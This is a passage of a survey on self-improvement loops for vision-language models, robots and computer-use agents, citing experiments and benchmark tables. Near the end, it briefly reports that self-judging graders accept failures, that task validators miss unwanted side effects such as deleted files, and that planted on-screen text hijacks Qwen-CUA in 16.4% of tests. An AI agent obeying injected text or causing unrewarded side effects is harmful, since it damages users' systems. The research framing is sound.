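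### What programs cannot check

Programs can verify only what a person or model can express as a program. These two loops still improved scores on tests that don't resemble their training exercises. After four rounds of EVE, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 2.3 points on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 5.1 on MM-Vet. VQS applies directly to natural images, and training improved the parser's agreement with human descriptions of photographs by 5.0 points.

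The three Qwen3-VL models improved less with VQS on questions about photographs. They gained 0.4 to 2.5 points on GQA, compared with 7.4 to 9.6 on MMMU, where many questions require combining facts from a chart or figure. Similarly, among the types of practice question, accuracy rose by 7.4 points on differences between chart values but fell by 0.2 on whether an object was present, probably because the model could already answer such questions.

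Letting the model write the programs would widen the range of questions, but it adds another source of error. When Heakl and colleagues tried this, only 85.3% of the questions matched what their programs computed, and the solver's average score was one point lower than with the handwritten templates. EVE avoids this mismatch by fixing the form of the question, but this limits it to questions about edits. Heng and colleagues acknowledge that operations on flat images can hardly express physical common sense, such as whether a stack of mugs will fall, and suggest using three-dimensional simulations.

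Omissions are also difficult to catch. VQS records at most ten objects in a photograph, so its record of a crowded shelf may be incomplete even if every entry is correct. The fact-check removed a question about a chart whose record stopped after 24 values, but the missing values were printed on that chart. Other questions have no fixed answer, such as whether four mugs are "many", why someone in a photograph looks worried, or which details a good caption should mention. For these, a loop still has to rely on the judgement of people or models.

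## Loops in models that both read and generate images

The loops described so far took their images from existing collections or from drawing programs. A unified multimodal model can generate its own images, then grade them by reading them or use them to practise reading. Suppose it is asked for four mugs and draws three. If it then counts the mugs in its drawing and answers "three", the mismatch reveals the error without outside help. But pairing the drawing with the original request as a training example would teach the model to read three mugs as four.

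A model can usefully grade its own images only if it reads images better than it generates them. *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement* (2025) compared the two abilities in several unified models and found that reading was generally ahead, because of poor generation rather than misunderstanding. This resembles the generation–verification gap that Song and colleagues measured in text models, except that here the model generates in one medium and checks in another.

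### Using reading to train drawing

UniCorn (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from BAGEL, an open unified model that uses about 7 billion parameters at a time. BAGEL writes 5,000 requests for images, draws eight images for each, and scores every image from 0 to 10 after explaining its reasoning. The best images become training targets for drawing. The model also trains on three other tasks built from the same data: writing the request that led to an image, predicting an image's score, and turning a poor image into a better one.

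These exercises were essential. When Han and colleagues trained BAGEL only on the drawings, its score for following short requests still rose from 71.0 to 72.3, but its MMMU score fell from 52.8 to 23.0, about what guessing would give. UniCorn runs a single round, so the damaged model was never reused, but in a second round it could no longer have judged its own drawings.

*Ask, Solve, Generate* (Thawkar, Venkatraman et al., 2026) adds a generator to a questioner and solver like EvoLMM's. Each role is a LoRA adapter on the same frozen model, and the only training data are 10,000 unlabelled images. The solver captions an image, and the generator makes a new image from the caption. The solver then answers the questioner's questions about both images. The generator's reward is higher when the answers match and when a caption of the new image resembles the original caption. The questioner and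 solver continue to train on their own questions, so the generator's grader changes during the loop.

Thawkar and colleagues trained BLIP3o-8B, another unified model, to read and generate images, both separately and together, to find out how much the two abilities help each other. GenEval tests whether generated images contain the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

| Training | MMMU (reading) | GenEval (drawing) |
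|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 84 |
| Reading only | 52.5 | 83 |
| Drawing only | 50.6 | 86 |
| Both | 52.8 | 87 |
| Both, using only self-generated images | 52.0 | 85 |

Most of the gain came from training each ability directly. Combining them added 0.3 points on MMMU and 1 on GenEval. The model's own images could replace the collected ones, but worked slightly less well. Training all the weights instead of the adapters lowered the model's scores below where they started, to 50.2 on MMMU and 83 on GenEval.

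*UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses written criticism instead of a score. A critic lists the errors in a drawing, and a language model rewrites the request to prevent them. Two copies of the image generator then work on the same half-finished image, a teacher given the rewritten request and a student given the original. Training moves the student's next step towards the teacher's, so the student gradually learns to draw what it would previously have drawn only after criticism.

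Training the generator turns self-refinement into self-improvement and greatly reduces the time per image. The trained generator scored 0.818 on GenEval and took 4 seconds per image. The untrained generator scored 0.826 with one round of criticism and redrawing, but took 51 seconds.

UniEvo-VL is less self-contained than the other two designs because its critic is a separate model that never changes. Its GenEval score depended heavily on the choice of critic, rising from 0.747 to 0.808 with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and to 0.882 with GPT-5.6-Luna. UniCorn benefited much less from an outside model. When Han and colleagues had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model construct the training data, scores on three drawing benchmarks changed by −1.0 to +2.3 points. They suggest that BAGEL struggles to imitate a much stronger model's output.

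Wu and colleagues also tried redrawing each image from the rewritten request and training only if the critic accepted the result. With Qwen3-VL as the critic, the score for rendering text in images fell from 0.771 to 0.761 without this check and rose to 0.790 with it, although the two runs also differed in some other settings. On all three tasks, scores rose most on requests the original generator had handled badly and fell by 1 to 4 points out of 100 on requests it had handled well.

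| Design | Model | Source of the grades | GenEval, in % | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniCorn | BAGEL | The model itself | 78 → 82 | 52.8 → 53.8 |
| Ask, Solve, Generate | BAGEL | The model's solver, which also trains | 82 → 85 | 55.3 → 58.8 |
| UniEvo-VL | Qwen-Image-2512 | A separate, fixed critic | 74.7 → 80.8 | Reading not trained |

BAGEL's two starting scores on GenEval differ by 4 points, which is as much as either method gained, so only the change within each row is informative.

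### Using drawings to train reading

*Dreaming in Flow* (Hao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on using a model's image generation to improve its image reading than on the reverse. The model, BAGEL, draws an image from a prompt, then twice captions its latest image and draws a new one from the caption. It then learns to judge the same statements as true of all three images, and to give different judgements for an unrelated image. Training on 2,000 prompts and no photographs raised its accuracy on HallusionBench from 51.8% to 59.4%. Its score on SEED-Bench, a broader test of image reading, barely changed (78.6 to 78.7).

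Hao and colleagues warn that training a model naively on its own generated images can amplify its errors, a risk in any loop where a captioner and an image generator supply each other's training data without verification. They therefore penalise the model for moving away from a frozen copy of the original. Removing this penalty from the image-generation side lowered the GenEval score by 0.9 points, more than removing any other part of the method.

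Other teams have had less success with some designs of this kind. *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models* (Zhou, Gan and Wang, 2026) re-ran UniRL and SUDER, the two examples at the highest level of independence in the survey by Deng and colleagues. On Janus-Pro-1B, a small unified model, the average over nine reading benchmarks fell from 56.9 to 55.7 with UniRL and to 56.3 with SUDER, and GenEval changed by less than a point. Hao and colleagues re-ran SRUM, which rewards drawings according to the model's own reading of them, and BAGEL's GenEval score fell from 84.3 to 81.1. Both teams were testing competitors to their own methods and may not have tuned them as carefully, but a published gain on one model may still not carry over to another.

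### A loop for drawing charts

All these designs depend on some model's opinion of an image. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models*, instead establish what is correct by running programs, as EVE does. They chose charts because a program that draws a chart can also provide an exact record of its contents. Their loop has four roles:

- The Painter draws a chart from a written request.
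- The Inspector answers questions about an image.
- The Coder writes a plotting program from a specification, which lists everything that the chart must contain.
- The Executor, ordinary software outside the model, runs the program, records what it drew, and compares the record with the specification.

The Painter, Inspector and Coder are all the same BAGEL model, after preliminary training on plotting code and charts. The Inspector and Coder share its 7.6 billion understanding weights. The Painter also uses these weights to process each request, but generates images with another 6.5 billion.

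Unlike UniCorn, the loop never trains the Painter on its own drawings. It uses them only to find out what the Painter gets wrong, and the Coder's programs produce the charts for training. One round has five steps:

1. The Painter draws charts for 336 fixed requests, 48 for each of seven chart types.
2. The Inspector answers questions about every drawing, such as what the title is or which colour represents sales. A program compares the answers with the specification and marks each requirement as met, violated or unresolved.
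3. Fixed rules turn the error rates into a plan for the new data.
4. The Coder writes two programs for each specification in the plan, and the Executor runs and checks them. The loop keeps the first program that passes, and collects 21,000 new charts in this way.
5. One joint update trains the Painter, Inspector and Coder. The next round starts from the new weights.

The plan divides the data among pairs of a chart type and a feature, such as line charts and their number of series. It spreads 20% of the budget evenly, to keep existing skills in practice. The other 80% is split in proportion to error rates, with a limit of three times the average so that no single pair dominates a round. If there were only ten pairs, one that accounted for 15% of the total error would receive 2% of the budget from the even part and 12% from the rest, or 14% instead of an equal share of 10%. The plan moves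 to harder charts when accuracy on a pair reaches 80%, and returns to easier ones if it later drops below 60%.

The Inspector's data also needs to include charts with mistakes. The loop makes these by changing one property of a specification, such as by swapping the colours of two series, and redrawing the chart. The Executor labels each question according to what the altered chart shows. The share of each type of mistake depends on its weight, which is how often the Painter makes it multiplied by how often the Inspector misses it. A mistake that the Painter makes in 20% of its charts and the Inspector misses 30% of the time has a weight of 0.06, while one that appears in 40% of charts but is missed only 5% of the time has a weight of 0.02.

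An unreliable Inspector would distort the plan, so Wang and colleagues test it on program-drawn charts with known contents. If it wrongly rejects 10% of the legends in correct charts of one type, the loop adds 10 points to the Painter's measured accuracy on legends for that type. Text-recognition software separately checks the words in the Painter's drawings.

The joint update runs for 704 steps, each of which adjusts both sets of weights using 128 drawing examples and 128 examples of reading and coding. New verified charts make up 70% of the drawing examples, and the rest are earlier charts, general images and image edits. Wang and colleagues also tried training each set of weights with the other frozen, then merging the two. On the chart questions of StructT2IBench, an existing benchmark, one round of this separate training raised the Painter's score from 11.0% to 11.7%, while the joint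 update raised it to 20.6% with the same data. After separate training, the Painter reads requests through understanding weights that differ from the ones it trained with.

### Three rounds of results

Wang and colleagues wrote their own test, BasicChartBench, with 52,169 questions about 840 charts. A separate judge model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, answers the questions from the Painter's drawings, and a program compares its answers with the specifications. On correct charts, the judge answers 98.3% of the questions correctly. BizGenEval, the third benchmark in the table, tests commercial graphics.

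| Benchmark | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicChartBench | 26.6 | 29.9 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| StructT2IBench, charts | 11.0 | 20.6 | 25.3 | 26.7 |
| BizGenEval | 7.6 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 16.5 |

The Painter improved in every round on all three, although more than half of each gain came in the first round. Progress on BasicChartBench was uneven. Accuracy rose from 0.1% to 26.9% on chart titles and from 75.9% to 95.9% on axis label format, which together account for about a third of the total gain. Accuracy on legend position rose from 20.2% to 54.8%. But accuracy fell from 80.9% to 73.4% on the letters that identify a figure's panels, and from 33.9% to 21.4% on the number of rows in heatmaps, which were not among the seven chart types.

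For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the Painter for another 1,600 steps on its original data, and it reached 27.3% on BasicChartBench. That is slightly more training than the loop's first two rounds, so it is fairest to compare this result with the loop's 30.8% after two rounds, not its final 31.7%.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new charts, because continued training changed only the Painter's weights, while the loop changed the whole model. On StructT2IBench, continued training reached 11.5%, almost the same as the 11.7% from training on the loop's own data with the two sets of weights updated separately. Much of the loop's advantage on that benchmark may therefore come from training the two sets together.

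### What recursion adds

Two other versions of the loop keep the verified charts and the joint update. One spreads the data evenly over chart types and features, without any diagnosis. The other diagnoses only the starting model, follows the resulting plan in both rounds, and has the starting model write all the programs. Training still continues from the latest weights, but the improved model has no influence on the data. Comparing this version with the full loop therefore tests recursion itself. The table gives the scores after two rounds:

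| Version | BasicChartBench | StructT2IBench, charts | BizGenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training | 27.3 | 11.5 | – |
| Verified charts, no diagnosis | 30.2 | 23.6 | – |
| Verified charts, one diagnosis | 31.1 | 24.1 | 13.3 |
| Full loop, new diagnosis each round | 30.8 | 25.3 | 15.5 |

Without any diagnosis, the Painter achieved more than 85% of the full loop's gain on both BasicChartBench and StructT2IBench. Compared with using one diagnosis, adding a new one in the second round lowered the Painter's score by 0.3 points on BasicChartBench, which checks charts in the most detail, but raised it by 1.2 points on StructT2IBench and 2.2 on BizGenEval. Recursion seems to help somewhat, but these are small differences between single scores.

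Results for the other roles are equally mixed. After two rounds, 65.1% of the full loop's test programs ran successfully, compared with 61.2% for the version with one diagnosis, a difference of nine programs out of 232. But the full loop's Inspector answered 89.9% of questions about a fixed set of charts correctly, compared with 92.7% with one diagnosis and 93.2% with none. Its accuracy recovered to 94.2% in the third round, but the other versions had only two rounds. A longer comparison would be useful, since an initial diagnosis should become less relevant as the model changes.

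MATE, a method from Zhou and colleagues, provides a second test of recursion. The model writes several descriptions of an image and is trained on the one that is hardest for it to turn back into a similar image. It also does the reverse, generating several images from a text and then describing them. The hardest outputs become the starting points for the next epoch, so the data change with the model. A frozen outside model scores the results.

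Over five epochs of recursive training, in which the starting images and texts changed between epochs, Janus-Pro-1B's average on two drawing benchmarks rose from 78.3 to 80.3. When every epoch started from the original images and texts, it rose to 79.9. The reading average rose from 56.9 to between 57.6 and 57.8 in both versions. Recursion therefore added at most 0.4 points, a result Zhou and colleagues call suggestive because they ran each version only once. *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement* reports better performance from a related method, in which the model returns, as it improves, to examples it could make little use of at first.

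### What correct labels did not prevent

The Inspector in the chart loop learned to find planted errors in program-drawn charts. Its accuracy on questions about the altered property rose from 60.0% to 96.6% in one round and stayed above 95%. But the diagnosis depends on how well the Inspector reads the Painter's drawings, and it became too lenient when judging them.

Wang and colleagues had each round's Inspector and the outside judge check the same drawings, using 9,298 questions about 555 charts. Over two rounds, the share of requirements that the Painter met rose from 41.5% to 53.0% according to the Inspector, but from 38.9% to 44.2% according to the judge, less than half as much. The judge ran out of space on about 12% of its answers, which counted as not met. This makes its scores somewhat low, but doesn't alone explain why the gap between the two grew from 2.6 to 8.8 points. They disagreed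 most about the type of chart. The Inspector accepted it in 45.8% of cases at the start and 90.8% after one round, while the judge's figure rose only from 68.5% to 71.8%.

Execution could not prevent this because the Painter's drawings have no program behind them. The Executor can label a bar chart exactly if code drew it, but it has no record of what a smudged shape halfway between a bar and a line was supposed to be. The Inspector therefore learned from clean charts, some with one deliberate mistake, and then had to judge drawings with very different faults. Its tests also used program-drawn charts. The correction for wrongly rejected features can only raise the Painter's measured accuracy, so it guards against an Inspector that is too strict but not one that is too lenient. Text recognition examines the Painter's drawings, but it checks only the words in them.

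The leniency could have distorted the choice of charts. If the Inspector accepts incorrect features, the plan gives them less data and moves on to harder charts too soon. This may be one reason the new diagnosis did not help on BasicChartBench, as the original Inspector's overall score for the Painter was closer to the judge's, but Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. The leniency did not put false labels into the training data, since every new chart still had to pass the Executor's checks.

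The Painter also remained very poor at drawing values. More than a quarter of the questions in BasicChartBench ask for the value of a bar, point or other mark, and an answer counts as correct if it is within 5 units or 10% of the target. Accuracy on these questions rose from 0.4% to only 3.0% in three rounds, although the judge answers 96.5% of them correctly on program-drawn charts. The Inspector can detect such errors. In one example, it marked as wrong exactly the three values that the Painter had drawn far too low, and the Painter drew them correctly after a fourth round. But the Painter learns only by imitating correct charts, which has not taught it to work out a bar's height from a number.

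The model also lost some general knowledge during the loop. Its MMMU score fell in every round, from 52.1 to 50.0, 49.8 and 48.9. Its scores on other general tests rose, from 82.9 to 84.6 on GenEval and from 82.7 to 83.9 on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test of reading images. Its MM-Vet score rose from 50.3 to 57.1, but the median length of its answers on that test grew from 5 words to 51, and Wang and colleagues think the fuller answers may account for part of the gain.

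MMMU requires university-level knowledge and reasoning over several steps, which short questions about charts and plotting programs do not exercise. An example can be correct and still move the weights away from abilities it doesn't use. The Executor checks examples one at a time, so it cannot detect that the dataset has too few examples of some kind. Preventing this loss depends on replay data. Wang and colleagues blame the small share of general visual data among the Inspector's examples, which the main text of their paper gives as 5% and the appendix as 15%. The joint update may have added to the loss, since the MMMU score after one round was 50.0 with the joint update and 50.9 with separate ones. However, separate updates would have given up most of the improvement in drawing.

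## Loops that learn from acting on screens and in the physical world

An agent is a model whose actions, such as clicking a button or moving a robot's arm, change what it sees next, unlike a model answering questions about a fixed photograph. The agent's policy is the probability it gives to each possible action in each situation. These loops train on trajectories, which are records of everything the agent observed and did in one attempt at a task.

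### The policy determines which states the agent reaches

The probability of a trajectory τ with observations o and actions a is

p(τ) = p(o₀) × π(a₀|o₀) × p(o₁|o₀, a₀) × π(a₁|o₁) × p(o₂|o₁, a₁) × …

The factors marked π are the policy, which training can change. The others belong to the environment, meaning the computer or the physical world. If the policy nearly always fails at some point, every trajectory that gets past it has a probability close to zero, so the loop collects almost no data from later in the task.

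Suppose a robot makes espresso in seven stages, from picking up the filter holder to serving the cup. If it completes each stage half the time, about 5 of 300 attempts reach the last stage. If it completes each stage 80% of the time, about 79 do. Improving at the early stages therefore produces more data about the later ones, a benefit that a loop over a fixed set of photographs doesn't have. But a robot that always drops the filter holder never reaches the later stages, so more attempts won't teach it to serve the cup.

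Human demonstrations cover only some of the situations a model needs to learn from, because people rarely get into the same trouble as the model. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) addresses this for an agent that operates computers and phones. Annotators follow the agent during a live attempt, and at each step they accept one of its proposed actions or substitute a better one. The corrections therefore cover the screens that the current model reaches.

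Developers can also start the agent partway through a task. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab, describes building long tasks in phases and saving the computer's state at the end of each one as the starting point for the next. This is mainly meant to make long tasks easier to construct and check, but a saved state can also give a weak agent access to screens it might never reach on its own.

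### One cycle on a computer

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCUA*, trained an agent that sees only screenshots and acts with mouse and keyboard. One of its tasks might be to sort a sales spreadsheet by price and save it. A cycle has five steps:

1. The agent attempts the tasks in virtual machines, which are simulated computers. It makes more attempts at tasks that it solves only some of the time.
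2. A program called a validator inspects the final state of the computer. For the spreadsheet, it could open the saved file and check the order of the rows.
3. A judge model removes redundant steps from the successful trajectories. Without this cleaning, the trained agent could end up clicking the same spot endlessly.
4. The loop turns failed trajectories into preference pairs.
5. The model trains on the successes, mixed with general data, and then on the preference pairs. The new model returns to step 1.

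In step 4, the loop compares a failed trajectory with a successful one and finds the first point where the actions differ even though the computer is in an equivalent state. One preference pair ranks the successful action above the wrong one. Another starts from the screen just after the mistake and ranks noticing and fixing it above carrying on. This is more precise than ranking whole trajectories, because a failed attempt of 40 steps may contain only one bad click.

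The validator uses information that the agent's own judgement leaves out. An agent may conclude that it saved a file because it clicked "Save", but the validator can check the file on the disk. The validator also accepts any route to the right result, so nobody has to write down a correct sequence of clicks. The survey by Deng and colleagues rates feedback from an environment as robust and efficient to use, but hard to set up for many tasks.

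Xue and colleagues had a vision-language model write each task together with its validator, and ran the code to make sure it worked. People checked the validators by inspecting tasks on which the validator and a separate reward model gave very different pass rates, so they did not need to label each attempt.

In one experiment, Xue and colleagues trained OpenCUA-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, on successful attempts only. The gains are on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications:

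| Round | Training examples | Starting weights | Total gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | Original model | 2.61 |
| 2 | 226,000 | Round 1 | 6.79 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | Original model | 8.12 |

The third round added only 1.33 points with more than four times as much data. Because the dataset grew each time, the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having a better model collect the data.

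A separate test ran the full cycle, with preference pairs, on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The model's success rate rose from 41.0% to 56.7%, but almost half of that gain came from a larger set of possible actions and a warm-up on prepared examples. Learning from its own attempts added 6.3 points in the first cycle and 1.9 in the second. OpenCUA-72B gained 6.7 and 1.8 points in the same two cycles.

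The 32-billion-parameter model also lost general ability, falling from 78.1 to 68.1 on MMMU. Xue and colleagues attribute the drop to their replay data, which contained no written reasoning, whereas Qwen3-VL normally reasons at length. They had prepared the data for OpenCUA-72B, which fell only from 60.7 to 59.2 when trained with it. Replay data may therefore have to match a model's usual way of answering as well as cover the right subjects.

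### What later computer-use loops pass on

EvoCUA's 56.7% was the best result for an open model in January 2026. By August, Qwen-CUA had reached 86.2% on the same benchmark, compared with 73.3% for Qwen3.7, the team's general model. Qwen-CUA is far larger than most models in published loops, with 397 billion parameters, of which it uses 17 billion at a time.

In each iteration, the Qwen team looks for tasks that the current model fails and applications in which it is weak. Stronger teacher models produce new demonstrations of the failed tasks, and people record more in specialised software such as Blender. Supervised training then restarts from the same earlier checkpoint each time, so improvements carry over only through the data. Reinforcement learning follows, on tasks that the newly trained model solves in one to seven of eight attempts.

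*Qwen-CUA* plots a score for each development checkpoint but warns that the curve is not a controlled measurement, because the teachers, data and tasks all changed between iterations. Results within the last reinforcement-learning run are easier to interpret. The score on held-out tasks rose from 0.734 to 0.770 after 800 updates, then fell to 0.762 by update 1,000, and the team kept the earlier checkpoint.

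UI-TARS-2 puts trajectories that pass a check into the next round's supervised fine-tuning and those that fail into an earlier stage of broad pre-training, where the material can be less polished. The developers say this wastes no data, but their report includes no measurement of what the failed trajectories contribute.

Gains in one application may not carry over to another. *EE-MCP* (2026) describes a loop that generates new tasks targeting an agent's weaknesses and trains it on expert trajectories and its own successes. After one round, the agent's pass rate on 45 tasks in the Chrome browser rose from 60.0% to 77.8%, the highest it reached. On 30 tasks in the code editor VS Code, the trained agent scored 43.3%, down from 53.3% before training. A bank of stored experience, used without changing the weights, raised the VS Code score from 53.3% to 63.3%. Each of these VS Code changes amounts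 to only three tasks, so the drop is weak evidence that training did harm, but there is no sign that training helped there.

### A robot loop in which people judge success

Jiang treats the resources needed for each attempt and the accuracy of its feedback as the two main limits on loops for agents. Both are usually more restrictive for robots. EvoCUA's platform can run more than 100,000 virtual machines at once, but a robot can fold only one shirt at a time, and a program can't check the result by opening a file.

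The company Physical Intelligence designed a loop called RECAP that uses every attempt, good or bad (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*). The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. It combines a language model of 4 billion parameters with another 860 million parameters for the movements. Human raters judge each attempt on several aspects of quality, which together determine whether it was a success. For a T-shirt, the robot has 200 seconds to fold it and put it on the stack.

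A second model, the value function, learns from these judgements to estimate how well an attempt is going. Each step costs 1 point, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. The value V of a promising state is therefore minus the number of steps that remain. The advantage of an action compares what the model expected before it with what it expects N steps later:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(after N steps) − V(before)

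Suppose the value function predicts 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the action saved ten steps. If the robot fumbles and the prediction rises to 120, the advantage is −30. (Amin and colleagues rescale the values, but the comparison works in the same way.)

The policy then trains on all the actions, each with added text that marks its advantage as positive or negative. It learns what both good and bad actions look like, and it receives the "positive" label when it controls the robot. Actions that a human operator took to correct the robot always count as positive.

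Amin and colleagues ran two rounds on two tasks. Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it reflects both reliability and speed.

| Task | Attempts per round | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, none with corrections | Success rate above 90% | Throughput about 50% above the start |
| Assembling boxes | 600 alone and 360 with corrections | Success rate up, throughput down | Throughput about twice the start |

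By the end of the loop, the robot folded the box in about 90% of attempts and labelled it in about 90%, within a ten-minute limit. Most of the remaining failures came from running out of time. A developer who had stopped after one round might have concluded from the throughput that the loop was failing.

The training method mattered as well as the attempts used as data. On the T-shirt task, Amin and colleagues used the same data to train policies with two methods, a version of PPO and one that gives poor actions little weight. Both struggled to improve on the starting policy.

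Like the Qwen team, they restart each round from the pre-trained weights because they found this helped avoid drift. They also restart the value function, but they keep the robot's attempts from every round.

People still judged every attempt, reset the scene and, for the boxes, took over when the robot had trouble. Their judgements could also change specific behaviours. In a stricter test, a folded shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and faced up, which the starting policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

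### A robot loop that detects success automatically

A model can take over the judging if it has learned what progress looks like. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, started with a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model and human demonstrations. They trained it both to imitate the demonstrated actions and to predict d, the number of steps left until the goal. The reward for an action is the drop in that number:

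r = d(before) − d(after)

If the prediction falls from 40 to 37, the action gets a reward of 3. If the robot then drops what it is holding and the prediction jumps to 60, the reward is -23. The attempt counts as a success once the prediction falls below a small threshold. A frozen copy of the model makes these predictions. The loop runs online, collecting a batch of attempts, updating the policy, discarding the batch and starting again.

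Ghasemipour and colleagues tested this on three or four real robots that push coloured blocks around a table. In about 20 hours, the success rate rose from about 62% to about 87%. One person watched all the robots and reset a table if a block fell off or five minutes had passed since its blocks were last shuffled. In simulation, eight times as many demonstrations raised the success rate from 45% to 60%. Practice raised it from 45% to 75%, using only 10% as much robot time as the original demonstrations.

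The same loop also taught a skill that was not in the demonstrations. Two robots started with a policy that had already improved itself on blocks and practised pushing a plastic banana, which tends to spin when pushed in the wrong place. After eight hours, their success rate had risen from about 63% to 85%, and they had learned to push the banana at the middle or the tips.

This ability depended on the judge's pre-training on web images and text. When Ghasemipour and colleagues used a judge without that pre-training, the policy hardly improved in the runs with few demonstrations.

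*Self-Improving Embodied Agents (2026)*, a survey, covers a more recent robot model that learned from its own trajectories after they were checked. It succeeded in 60% of real trials on a two-armed robot it had never trained on, while the original model succeeded in none. It also showed no measurable loss on nine tests of reasoning, coding and vision, so a decline like EvoCUA's is avoidable.

### False successes, unsafe attempts and untried tasks

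The environment always produces a real outcome, but the loop still has to detect it. In one simulated task, Ghasemipour and colleagues' robot had to push a peg all the way into a socket, and none of the four cameras showed whether the peg had reached the end. They had to add a reward based on the simulator's record, which a physical robot would not have. Their judge may also misclassify kinds of failure absent from the demonstrations.

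Checks run by programs can be wrong too. Xue and colleagues found that some of the validators their model wrote had faulty logic, and they built tools that show tasks and results side by side to catch these errors before training.

Some website tasks have no program to check the result, so UI-TARS-2 judges its own attempts from the text of the whole history and the last five screenshots. On 300 attempts labelled by people, its judgments scored an F1 of 83.8 out of 100, which falls both when the judge accepts failures and when it rejects successes. Accepting failures was the more noticeable problem. The developers argue that training still worked because a failed attempt usually contains many correct steps, which should be rewarded.

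That argument is weaker for hard tasks. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 15% of failures. If the agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts, only 4% of the accepted trajectories are failures. If it succeeds in 20%, 40% of them are failures. The same judge therefore produces much worse data on the tasks the agent most needs to learn. Training too long against an imperfect judge may also lower performance. Ghasemipour and colleagues saw success rates fall when they kept training past the peak, though they did not establish the cause.

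Safety needs separate attention because these loops mostly reward finishing the task. A validator that checks the order of rows in a spreadsheet would not detect that the agent had also deleted another file. Such a mistake does no harm in a virtual machine, so the agent can practice safely, but without a penalty it has no incentive to avoid the mistake later.

Real screens can also contain text planted by an attacker. In tests, 16.4% of such attacks succeeded against Qwen-CUA, down from 36.6% for Qwen3.7 but above the 0.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In a demonstration of the team's browser extension, the agent asks the user to confirm consequential steps.

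A loop learns little about tasks that the agent never completes. Qwen-CUA's filter drops a task from reinforcement learning if the agent fails it in all eight attempts. A task that the agent can solve 5% of the time would be dropped about two times in three, even though it might be the most useful one to practise. Teachers and human demonstrators have to make up for this. RECAP likewise relies on chance variation in the robot's movements and on human corrections to discover anything new.

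More attempts do not help if the agent lacks an action the task requires. Xue and colleagues found that some spreadsheet tasks were practically impossible for an agent that could not triple-click or hold down Shift. Redefining the set of actions raised the success rate of their 32-billion-parameter model by 4.8 points, more than twice the gain from its second cycle of learning from experience.

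## How the data narrow from round to round, and how to prevent it

Training data can lose much of their variety even when a loop accepts only correct examples. Suppose half the questions in a loop are easy and half are hard. The model answers each question eight times and is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 10% of the time on hard ones. A program keeps every correct answer. On average, an easy question yields 7.2 training examples and a hard one yields 0.8, so easy questions supply 90% of the data. About 43% of the hard questions supply nothing, because the model fails all eight attempts.

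The next round can widen the gap. Suppose that training on these examples raises accuracy to 98% on easy questions but lowers it to 8% on hard ones, because the model has mostly practised short solutions. Easy questions then supply 92% of the data, and 51% of the hard questions supply none. If accuracy on the hard questions had instead doubled to 20%, the easy share would have fallen to 83%.

Developers can change the balance in the first round by changing what they keep:

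| Examples kept | Per easy question | Per hard question | Easy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct answer from 8 attempts | 7.2 | 0.8 | 90% |
| Every correct answer from 16 attempts | 14.4 | 1.6 | 90% |
| At most four correct answers from 8 attempts | 4.0 | 0.8 | 83% |
| Correct answers from 8 attempts, repeated to make eight | 8.0 | 4.6 | 64% |

A cap of four lowers the share of easy examples by discarding some of them, which shrinks the dataset by 40% and adds no hard examples. Doubling the attempts cuts the share of hard questions with no examples from 43% to 19%, but leaves the proportions of easy and hard examples unchanged. Repeating examples changes the balance most, although the copies add no new information.

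### The Matthew effect

Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, found this kind of imbalance in a real loop. They called it the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the tendency of the rich to get richer. Their loop ran for five rounds on about 7,200 mathematical questions with diagrams and kept the answers that matched the known ones. To measure difficulty, they had Qwen2-VL-7B answer each question 64 times, then divided the questions into five levels of roughly equal size.

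With 16 attempts per question, the easiest level supplied 51.1% of the training examples and the hardest only 1.5%. In a run with four attempts, questions the model always answered correctly took up a growing share of the data from round to round, while those it got right only once gradually disappeared.

The answers also narrowed in form. With eight attempts, answers to the hardest questions became 56.5% shorter, ending at an average of 136 tokens (words or pieces of words). These questions had the longest answers in the first round and the shortest in the fifth. Some answers in the training data contained no reasoning.

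Sampling more attempts per question helped only at first. After one round, the model trained with 16 attempts per question scored 3.89 points higher on held-out questions than the one trained with four. After five rounds, it scored 0.39 points lower. This fits the arithmetic above, in which extra attempts add more hard questions to the data but don't correct the balance between easy and hard ones.

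Guo and colleagues retrained the original model in every round, so the narrowing could pass from one round to the next only through the data. Restarting from the original weights therefore doesn't prevent narrowing by itself. It may slow the narrowing, but they didn't compare it with continuing from the latest weights.

They tested four remedies:

- Threshold clipping keeps at most four correct answers to each question, chosen at random.
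- Repeat-based padding copies correct answers until every question that the model has solved at least once supplies the same number of examples.
- Adaptive-weighted resampling gives a question one extra attempt for each failed one.
- Guided resampling takes a correct solution to a question that has few of them, cuts it into steps, and has the model continue from each intermediate point.

The table gives the average after five rounds over three benchmarks, one of which has the same kind of questions as the training data:

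| Method | Qwen2-VL-7B, 8 attempts | Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 attempts | InternVL2.5-4B, 8 attempts | InternVL2.5-4B, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
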